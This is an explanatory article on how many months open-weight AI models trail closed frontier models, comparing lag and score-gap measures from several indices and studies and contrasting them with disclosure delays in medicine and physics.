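# How long frontier AI capabilities take to reach open-weight models, compared with the lags in medical and physics research

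## What is being timed, and between which events?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service or that of a partner the developer has chosen. For several years the most capable models have been closed, and open-weight models have matched their performance some months later, a delay called the open-weight lag. Most estimates of the lag for 2025 and 2026 fall between three and ten months, judging by *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

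In medicine, a clinical finding takes time to become routine care, and in physics, a team that gathers telescope data may have sole use of it for a fixed period. Whether such delays resemble the open-weight lag depends on which two events each one separates. Even within AI, people use "lag" for the time between several different pairs of events.

### What publishing the weights does

A language model turns one text into another by arithmetic, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in that arithmetic. A large model has many billions of weights. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about three trillion, according to its page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights (*Kimi-K3*, 2026). During training, the developer runs the model on a vast number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to move its outputs towards some objective.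 The weights then contain everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, a fairly short program and enough computing power can run the model without the training data or the months of computation that produced it.

Users of a closed model never receive its weights. They send text to machines that the developer controls and get back only the answer.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed the effects of publishing weights in 2024, under a presidential order. The review's *Background* chapter begins with customisation. Outsiders can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data, or shrink it by storing its weights less precisely. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from nothing. Further training can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, even if its developer trained it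 to refuse them. The developer can no longer see how people use the model or ban a user. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines, without sending its records to an outside company. AISI adds the advantage that no provider can alter or retire a model that its users hold themselves.

Publication is also permanent for practical purposes, because a company can't switch off downloaded weights as it can a service it runs. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere. Hosting sites can take copies down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, considers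 a real barrier to casual misuse but a weak one against anybody determined. NTIA adds that the largest models generally need commercial data centres, so legal demands may be more effective against them than against a model that fits on a laptop.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and many attach conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to AI models to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, gives the company credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". These limits don't matter much for measuring the lag, because the test is only whether people can get the weights and run them.

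### From the laboratory to ordinary use

A capability, say the ability to find a certain kind of flaw in software, may pass through the following events on its way from the company that first achieves it to everyone else:

1. It exists inside the company, where staff test the model and perhaps use it in their own work.
2. The company announces or demonstrates it.
3. Selected partners get access, before the public or instead of the public. This is a restricted release.
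4. The public gets access through a service.
5. An open-weight model matches it.
6. A model at that level runs on hardware that an individual can own.
7. Large numbers of people use it.

Few capabilities go through the list in order, and some never get to the end. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may keep a model for its own use throughout the model's life. A developer who publishes weights on the day of the announcement skips the closed service altogether. A leak can also shorten a stage against the developer's wishes. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted version first and as weights later, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

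For Kimi K3, two of these events were ten days apart. Moonshot opened the model to subscribers on July 17, 2026, and had to stop taking new ones within three days because it lacked computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It released the weights on July 27. Until then, K3 was a closed model by the definition above, although it was widely expected to become open-weight. When Willison wrote about the weights release on July 27, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through one marketplace, most at Moonshot's own price.

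Every published lag is the time between two of these events, and the choice of events can change the result as much as the thing being measured. For example, Epoch AI's table of models lists two dates for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, its announcement on December 20, 2024, and its release on April 16, 2025. A later open-weight model's lag behind o3 is almost four months longer if measured from the announcement than from the release, even when there is no disagreement about what either model can do. The end point also varies. Epoch's comparisons of open and closed models measure to the date when any open-weight model catches up, however large a machine it needs, while its study of consumer hardware measures to the date when a model that fits on a consumer graphics card does so.

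The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. Outsiders can measure only the public frontier, which excludes models the public cannot use. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, whether for safety, for commercial reasons or to conceal their progress from rivals, so the lag behind the public frontier may understate the lag behind the actual frontier.

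The missing interval is the internal lead, the time between a capability existing inside a company and the public being able to use it. For instance, OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The end date of an internal lead is public, but the start date is harder to determine because it could be the day training finished, the day tests first revealed the ability, or the day employees began to rely on it. Usually only the company knows any of these dates.

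The term "internal deployment" is also unsettled. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the word "exclusively", because a company may use a model for sensitive work such as AI research whether or not customers can use it too. It proposes "unreleased models" as the term for those that only the developer can use. The broader definition of internal deployment seems better for regulators who want to know how a company uses AI internally. But an internal lead lasts only while outsiders lack access, so the relevant category for timing is unreleased models.

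A company may keep part of its lead after it releases a model, because some of what the model can do may stay internal for some time. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. They may also let a model run code on company servers or change working systems, which a public chatbot cannot do.

### Time behind and points behind

If an open-weight model released on date D scores S on some test, the open-weight lag is the time D − T, where T is the earliest date on which a publicly available closed model scored S or higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this formula to a widely used index of model scores.

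The score gap is the best closed model's score on a given day minus the best open-weight model's score on the same day.

The two are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a closed model scores 60 points on a test on January 1, and an open-weight model scores 60 on May 1. A second closed model comes out in April. Consider two versions of this example that differ only in how good that second model is.

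| | Slow frontier | Fast frontier |
|---|---|---|
| January 1: first closed model | 60 | 60 |
| April 1: second closed model | 62 | 80 |
| May 1: open-weight model | 60 | 60 |
| Open-weight lag on May 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Score gap on May 1 | 2 points | 20 points |

The lag is the same in both columns, but the score gap is ten times as large in the second. Someone choosing a model on May 1 would hardly notice the gap in the slow case but would certainly notice it in the fast one.

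The relation between the two can be written down. Let F(t) be the best closed score on date t. If the open-weight model has just reached the level that closed models reached L months ago, its score is F(t − L), and the score gap is F(t) − F(t − L). This is the lag multiplied by the average speed of the frontier over those L months:

score gap = lag × points gained per month

In the slow column the frontier gained half a point a month and in the fast column five points, which over four months gives the 2 and the 20. (The relation is exact only if some closed model landed on the open-weight model's score. In practice models jump past levels, and it holds roughly.)

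The lag can therefore change without the score gap changing, and the two can even move in opposite directions. If open-weight models stay four points behind while the frontier speeds up from half a point a month to five, the lag falls from eight months to less than one, even though the score gap is the same. A headline saying that open models are "catching up" could be based on either measure, so readers need to know which one it uses.

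A second problem is that the lag behind a closed model's record can be measured only once an open-weight model has matched it. AISI included this caution with its own figures in July 2026. Open-weight models had caught up with the previous winter's closed models on hacking tests, but AISI warned that this did not predict how soon they would match the much larger jump that two closed models had made in April.

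### Matching and disclosure

Matching happens when other people build an open-weight model that performs as well as a closed one, which they can do without the agreement of the closed model's developer. Disclosure happens when the people who hold a capability decide to share it. How long outsiders wait depends mostly on what rivals can do and afford in the case of matching, and on what the holder decides in the case of disclosure.

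Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the basic reason for matching. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the price of any fixed level of performance falls. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. They call this the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders do more with their budgets, which they call the performance effect, so followers can keep reaching old levels without ever narrowing the leader's advantage. They treat the release of weights as a separate route, by which a leader allows others to skip the cost of training.

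GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, was both released by its developer and replicated by others. OpenAI at first declined to release the full model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters. It published a version with 124 million parameters that month, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Only four research organisations outside the company, including Cornell University, had the full model. The delay was meant to leave time for studying misuse, but by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

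Two master's students at Brown University then replicated GPT-2 openly. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the pair, who had no earlier experience with language models, adapted another project's code, rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had upvoted, and trained a full-size model with about $50,000 of cloud computing. It predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most of the datasets they tried, and they published the weights. OpenAI released its own full-size model on November 5, 2019, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that motivated people can replicate language models even if the developer doesn't release them.

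So GPT-2 has two lags, one that ended with the students' model and a longer one that ended with OpenAI's. The first still depended partly on OpenAI, because the students worked from the company's published paper and used a text encoder it had released with the small versions. They also had to guess at details the paper left out, such as how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and they produced an equivalent of GPT-2 rather than a copy. Most matching probably combines independent work with help from the original developer in this way. The developer's contribution is greater when a model is trained on the outputs of a closed one, a practice called distillation, because the closed model's owner has then supplied part of the teaching material, willingly or not.

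Disclosures also vary in what they contain. OpenAI's paper of February 2019 described much of the method, but the company kept the full model. Developers who publish weights usually release a working model but not the method used to make it. A scientific paper is closer to OpenAI's paper than to a set of weights, because its readers learn what the researchers found and roughly how, but must supply their own laboratory. When a journal takes a year to publish a result, or a telescope team has exclusive use of its data for a year, that year is a wait for disclosure. The nearest counterpart in AI is the internal lead, or the ten days before Moonshot published K3's weights. The open-weight lag is mostly a wait for matching, and its counterpart in science would be the time a second laboratory needs to get the same result without the first one's data.

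## How many months behind are open-weight models, and is the lag shrinking?

Calculating a lag requires a score for each model, and no single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them) works well for this. Tests that separated the models of 2023 are too easy for those of 2026, and a model may be strong at coding but weak at science. Most estimates therefore use an index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On general indices, the best open-weight model in 2026 is estimated to be about two to six months behind the public frontier. After GPT-3's release in 2020, the lag was nearly two years. It has clearly shrunk since then, but it is much less clear that it has shrunk since 2024.

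### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, so two models can be compared even if they have not taken exactly the same tests. The scale has no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150.

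For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Edwards and Emberson did the following:

1. They picked the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those already released.
2. They looked back along the record of the best scores and found the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. They counted the days since that date.

The average of these daily counts is the lag.

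Step 2 says "significantly" because every ECI score contains some error, since it comes from a limited number of benchmark results. Epoch AI uses bootstrap resampling to measure the effect of this error. It draws a random sample from its full set of benchmark scores, with replacement, so some scores appear more than once and others drop out. It then recalculates every model's ECI from that sample and repeats this many times. Each repetition produces a slightly different ranking.

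An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the repetitions, even if it scores lower in all the others. Each comparison uses two scores from the same repetition, which cancels much of the error that pushes all the scores up or down together.

Under this rule, the average lag is four months. It rises to six if the open-weight model's best estimate must exceed the closed model's. The average score gap is 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11.

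The 5 percent rule favors open-weight models because it counts a model as caught up unless the data can exclude a tie. It also makes the lag look shorter for models with few benchmark results, because their scores are more uncertain and so they win more of the repetitions against better models.

The stricter rule has a weakness too, because tiny differences in score can change the measured lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, 2026, has an ECI of 148.22, just above the 148.13 of OpenAI's o3-pro. The first closed model with a higher score is therefore GPT-5, released 173 days earlier. If K2.5 had scored a tenth of a point less, the first would have been o3-pro, released 231 days earlier. A tenth of a point is far smaller than the error in either score, yet it changes the lag by almost two months. "Four to six months" is probably a fairer summary of this study than the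 four in its title.

The 8-point score gap includes no allowance for near misses. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI eight and a half months. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about twice as long as the four-month headline lag, so readers can't use the simple relation between lag and score gap to convert one figure into the other. The six-month figure fits the 8-point gap better because it also includes no allowance for near misses.

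The true lag may be longer than the measured one, partly because companies keep some models to themselves. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers have not seen. Missing scores, however, can lengthen the measured lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out with open weights on April 24, 2026, but had no ECI when the study appeared, so Kimi K2.6 remained the best open-weight model in the study's data for the last five weeks of the period. On another index, yaroslavvb found V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, the shortest lag of any record-setting open-weight model up to June 2026.

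### Three lags for one model

Kimi K2.6 is a useful case to work through by hand. Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026, and its ECI is 151.60. In Epoch AI's table, three closed models in turn set the record around that level:

| Closed model | Released | ECI | Days before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.00 | 256 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.21 | 195 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 | 153 |

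Among closed models with scores in the table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first to pass 151.60. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025, has no score and might have passed it earlier. K2.6 was released 153 days, or five months, after the first scored closed model at or above its level.

But someone who wanted to download a model as good as GPT-5 had to wait 256 days after GPT-5 came out, more than eight months. Both numbers are correct, because the frontier rose from 150.21 to 153.45 in a single jump and K2.6 scored between the two. Counting back to the top of the jump slightly overrates K2.6, while counting back to GPT-5 slightly underrates it.

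The 5 percent rule could give a third, shorter answer. The error ranges for K2.6 (148.44 to 159.28) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.79 to 161.36) mostly overlap. If K2.6 scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5 percent of repetitions, it counts as having caught up, and the lag is counted from the release of the first model significantly better than K2.6. If that model was GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.89 and came out on February 5, 2026, the lag would be about two and a half months. The published ranges don't show whether this is the right starting point, because the test compares the models' scores within each repetition.

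### Why the lag grows between releases

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a comparison published on December 3, reports two lags for the same model. Raschka, who writes books about language models, took the scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The Progress Index puts models from different years on one scale, whereas the tests in the firm's better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version.

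Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from a US company, scored 323. It was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1 and 177 days behind on December 3.

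The lag grew without either model getting worse, because the date on which a closed model first reached 337 is fixed. The time since then grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag then drops and starts growing again. Epoch AI's table shows a full cycle. Counted from the first closed model with a higher score, the lag was 173 days when Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and 255 days on April 19. The next day, Kimi K2.6 reduced it to 153 days.

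This can be written as a formula. If each record-setting open-weight model is L days behind at release, and a new one arrives every R days, then

average lag on a day chosen at random = L + R/2

and the lag just before the next release is almost L + R. An L of 64 days with a new record every 80 days, for example, would give an average of 104 days. Open-weight developers can therefore reduce the average lag in two ways, by matching closed models sooner or by releasing more often.

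The lag at release is the better measure of how quickly developers match a closed model, while the lag today measures how old the capability level of the best downloadable model is. Comparing one with the other creates false trends. For example, Epoch AI's four months is an average over days, so comparing it with the 64 days for K3.1 Pro would wrongly suggest that the lag halved between May and November. The 93 days are more comparable to Epoch AI's figure, although they come from a single day and a different index.

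By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. This changes the score gap but neither of Raschka's lags.

Raschka estimates that the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. For ten of those days, Moonshot had served the model without publishing the weights.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

According to the dates in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI published GPT-3, a text generator with 175 billion parameters, on May 28, 2020, and Meta released the weights of OPT-175B, a model of the same size, 23 months later, on May 2, 2022. This gap only approximates an open-weight lag, because it starts from a publication and neither model has an ECI score. The two models match in size and roughly in training computation, which is weaker evidence of equal capability than a test of what they could do.

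Other companies had built models on this scale earlier. Microsoft and Nvidia described one with 530 billion parameters in October 2021, and Google's DeepMind described one with 280 billion that December. Neither model's weights were released, and the public couldn't use either model. Rivals had therefore built a model larger than GPT-3 no more than 17 months after it, but the public waited at least another half year for a company willing to publish the weights of a model on this scale. Even then, Meta's licence excluded commercial use.

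Scores are available from GPT-4 onwards. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores and dates to show how long each closed model went without an open-weight model scoring higher.

| Closed model | ECI | First open-weight model with a higher ECI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.96 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.91 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 2 months |
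| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.00 | Phi-4 (December 2024) | 6 months |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.68 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.83 | Qwen3-235B, July version (July 2025) | 7 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.27 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.00 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.45 | none by May 28, 2026 | over 6 months |

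The wait fell sharply after GPT-4 and has gone up and down since. Waits for 2025 models are longer than most of those for 2024 models. Most of these numbers are on the high side because they use the strict rule, under which a near miss doesn't count. In an earlier study, Epoch AI credits DeepSeek-V2 with catching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored a point lower. But the table applies the same rule to every row, and it shows no sign that the wait kept shrinking after 2024.

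The top two rows also show how one release can support opposite claims about the lag. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to beat GPT-4, after 16 months, and also the first to beat GPT-4o, after ten weeks. The closed frontier had risen by only three points in the 14 months between those two OpenAI models. A writer who says that open-weight models took 16 months to catch up in 2024 and another who says that they were two months behind may both be describing this release, which Raschka puts 71 days behind.

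In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, the first widely noticed open-weight reasoning model, meaning a model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview and o1-mini the previous September. In an older Epoch AI comparison from just before R1, OpenAI's full o1 led Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest level of a mathematics test. R1 closed much of that gap within weeks. It scores above o1-mini on the ECI and three points below o1.

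R1's lag again depends on the index. By ECI, R1 was about five weeks behind, since o1 was the first closed model to score above it. Raschka gives a lag of 130 days, and counting back that far from R1's release gives September 12, 2024, the day o1-preview and o1-mini were released. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, also found that the gap was at its smallest for the period it covered around R1's release. It put the later lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

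For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI calculated an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its summary gave the lag as three months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The zero reflects a real period before o1-mini came out, when Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, within the study's margin of error.

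The move from three months in that study to four in 2026 is weak evidence that the lag is widening, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the two studies average differently. The October study averaged over ECI scores, measuring how much later open-weight models reached each level. The May study averaged over calendar time. A jump in closed models' scores that open-weight models took a long time to match has a large weight in the October average if it covers many points, and in the May average if it covers many days.

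Later figures also leave it unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the ECI score gap at 5 points on September 1, 2026, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8 for the first five months of the year. But the gap on any one day depends heavily on who released a model last, and Mozilla notes that it resets with every release cycle.

### Does each era need its own tests?

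All these trends rest on the assumption that one scale can measure models from several years. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, reject that assumption. They argue that people design a benchmark to distinguish between the models that exist at the time, and that it stops being informative once developers have improved their models so much that nearly all of them score close to the maximum.

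The series by yaroslavvb is a good example of the problem. It applies the 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to models going back to 2023, and the old models do so badly on the hard modern tests that their order is mostly noise. Solar Mini, a small model, ranked as the best open-weight model of early 2024, ahead of several that were stronger at the time, and yaroslavvb had to remove it by hand.

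Cloutier and colleagues instead divide the history into three eras, with separate benchmarks for each. For the early scaling era, up to 2024, they use school mathematics, general knowledge and short programming problems. For the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, they use competition mathematics and specialist questions. For the agentic era, from late 2025, they use long computer tasks, such as software engineering and web research. Within each era, they scale the results so that the best is 100 and average the benchmarks with equal weight.

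They describe a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and jumps ahead, others work out what it did and reproduce it, and the gap closes until the next jump. At the start of the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo had 75.7 points and Llama 2 70B had 39.9, a gap of 35.8. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek V3 was almost level with GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5. The reasoning era opened a new gap, but with R1 it was smaller, at 12.1 points. This fits the ECI waits in the table above, which are shortest for GPT-4o, late in the first era, and longer for the reasoning models that followed.

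Their main finding is that the time open-weight models take to match the first closed model of an era has halved with each new era. The lag was 8.5 months in the reasoning era, when an updated R1 passed o1-preview's level in May 2025, and 4.8 months in the agentic era, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. If 8.5 months was half the previous lag, the lag in the first era was about 17 months.

That is only three data points, and the last depends on which model marks the start of the agentic era. The study chose Opus 4.5 because experts generally regard it as the first reliable agent. But GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model of the same period, did better on the study's own benchmarks, and an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, took six months to pass it. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six rather than halving.

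The same article also gives the average time between major closed releases in each era, and this changes the picture. Dividing the catch-up time by that interval gives the lag in closed releases instead of months:

| Era | Time to match the first closed model | Average time between closed releases | Lag in releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | about 17 months (implied) | 213 days | 2.4 |
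| Reasoning | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

Measured in closed-model releases, the lag has not shrunk. Open-weight models still match an era's first closed model after two or three further closed releases, but those releases now come four times as fast, so the wait in months is shorter. This helps anyone who needs a fixed level of ability, but a company that uses open-weight models to compete with users of the newest closed model is about as many generations behind as it was in 2024.

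Benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own composite benchmark, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable and partly to how easily developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test.

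### A forecast for December 3, 2026

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag had been falling since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around December 3, 2026.

The title was partly a joke, because the article goes on to take its own forecast apart. Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks from the same firm. The average lag across them was just under five months, and the line through it was almost flat for the whole period. Most of the improvement had come from coding, where the lag had dropped from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks it had increased moderately. (On hacking tests, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on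 cyber*, finds a lag longer than that average.)

Raschka's comparison gives a figure for the forecast date, when the best open-weight model was 93 days, or about three months, behind. Of Raschka's two figures, this is the right one to use because Dborin also looked back from a given date rather than from a release. The test is not strict, because the forecast used the Intelligence Index and Raschka used the Progress Index. But the forecast required an open-weight model to match the best closed one, and on the Progress Index Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The flat line was closer, though nearly two months too high, and an average of 18 separate lags need not equal the lag on a combined score.

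There was already reason to distrust the straight line in June, because its slope depended on a high starting point that other indices don't share. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the lag was longest for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 was only three and a half months behind, because the first closed models to score above it were o1-mini and o1-preview. With that starting point, the lag had hardly changed in a year and a half.

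The decline came from coding, which was another reason to doubt that it would continue at the same rate. The coding lag had shrunk by more than a year, and with only a month or two left, it could not shrink by that much again. The combined lag could keep falling as quickly only if open-weight models began to catch up in the subjects where they had been falling further behind.

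## Why does the same model look two months behind on one test and eight on another?

DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on April 24, 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department (CAISI, 2026) interpreted DeepSeek's own benchmark results as showing that V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In the same evaluation, CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

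DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts V4 Pro's reasoning about three to six months behind the frontier. The report compares the model with three closed models on 22 tests, and many of the results are close. V4 Pro had the best rating in programming contests, 3206 against 3168 for GPT-5.4. It solved 80.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, against 80.8 percent for Opus 4.6. But on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored only 38.3 percent, against 54.1 for GPT-5.4 and 60.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

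The developer and the US government differ by two to five months, rather than six. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations) treats DeepSeek's estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. But the two-month figure can't be dismissed as a misreading, because yaroslavvb's estimate of 2.2 months for the same model came from an outside firm's index.

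### From right and wrong answers to months

CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and that chance rises towards 100 percent the further its ability exceeds the difficulty.

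CAISI estimated the θs and δs from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain has equal weight, and so does each benchmark within a domain.

The resulting scores are easiest to understand as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this model the odds are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which then depends only on their abilities. On the published scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten and 200 points multiply them by about three. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so

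odds ratio = 10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any particular task should therefore be about 14 times V4 Pro's. Opus 4.6 scored 999, which makes its odds about three times V4 Pro's.

How large this advantage looks in percentage points depends on how hard the task is:

| Task | V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 43% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% |

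On a test with equal numbers of all three kinds of task, V4 Pro would score 50 percent and GPT-5.5 would score 79. On a test with only the easy tasks, the difference would be less than five points, which could easily go undetected with 30 or 50 questions. A large difference in ability can therefore look like a tie on a test where most models score close to the maximum.

The last step is to find the earlier US model whose fitted score was closest to V4 Pro's, which was GPT-5. (The comparison is between the best Chinese and the best American models, rather than between open-weight and closed ones.)

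### Three tests out of nine

CAISI published V4 Pro's results on nine benchmarks. Here they are in order of how far it fell behind GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
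| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96% | 95% | 96% |

V4 Pro is 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on the first three tests and at most seven points behind on the rest. Both models came out in April, so V4 Pro would have no lag if judged by PUMaC alone.

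A single ability score describes these results badly. V4 Pro's fitted score of 800 is 199 points below that of Opus 4.6, so it should have done worse than Opus on every test, but it did better on four of the nine. The score falls between the level of its mathematics and science results, which nearly match the frontier, and that of its other results, which are well behind.

The first three tests largely determine where that compromise falls. In this table, CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain, and PortBench is one of two, so together the three have half the weight. Their real influence is probably greater, because it is hard to tell which model is better from tests where both score near the maximum.

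In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of a newsletter about open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) object to all three benchmark results. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive tasks and estimated its results on the rest with a fitted statistical model. PortBench is private, and CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores use a different method from the public leaderboard's. They also point out that the gap on Epoch AI's index has mostly stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek-R1 was released.

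Brand and Lambert also criticise the software CAISI used to run the models. An AI agent needs a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI used a simple standard one with a fixed limit on text, but Brand and Lambert argue that models should work in the coding tools their developers trained them to use. Every model had the same program, so this choice affects the measured lag only if it hurt V4 Pro more than the others.

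Results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that the government's test setup may have handicapped V4 Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 that are 0.2 points apart, with V4 Pro running in DeepSeek's own software. In the government's results, the gap is five points, because V4 Pro scores almost seven points lower than in the paper and Opus only two points lower. This is one benchmark, and a handicap of that size would explain little of the 34-point difference on PortBench.

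### Is the US government a fair judge?

The US government regards China as a rival in AI, and CAISI announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models under a headline about their "shortcomings and risks". Outsiders can't rerun PortBench because its tasks are unpublished. This keeps developers from training on the tasks, but it also means everyone else has to trust the evaluator.

CAISI's main defence is that it chose its benchmarks in advance, not by their results. It also ran V4 Pro on its own machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check for errors. Some of its published findings favour DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

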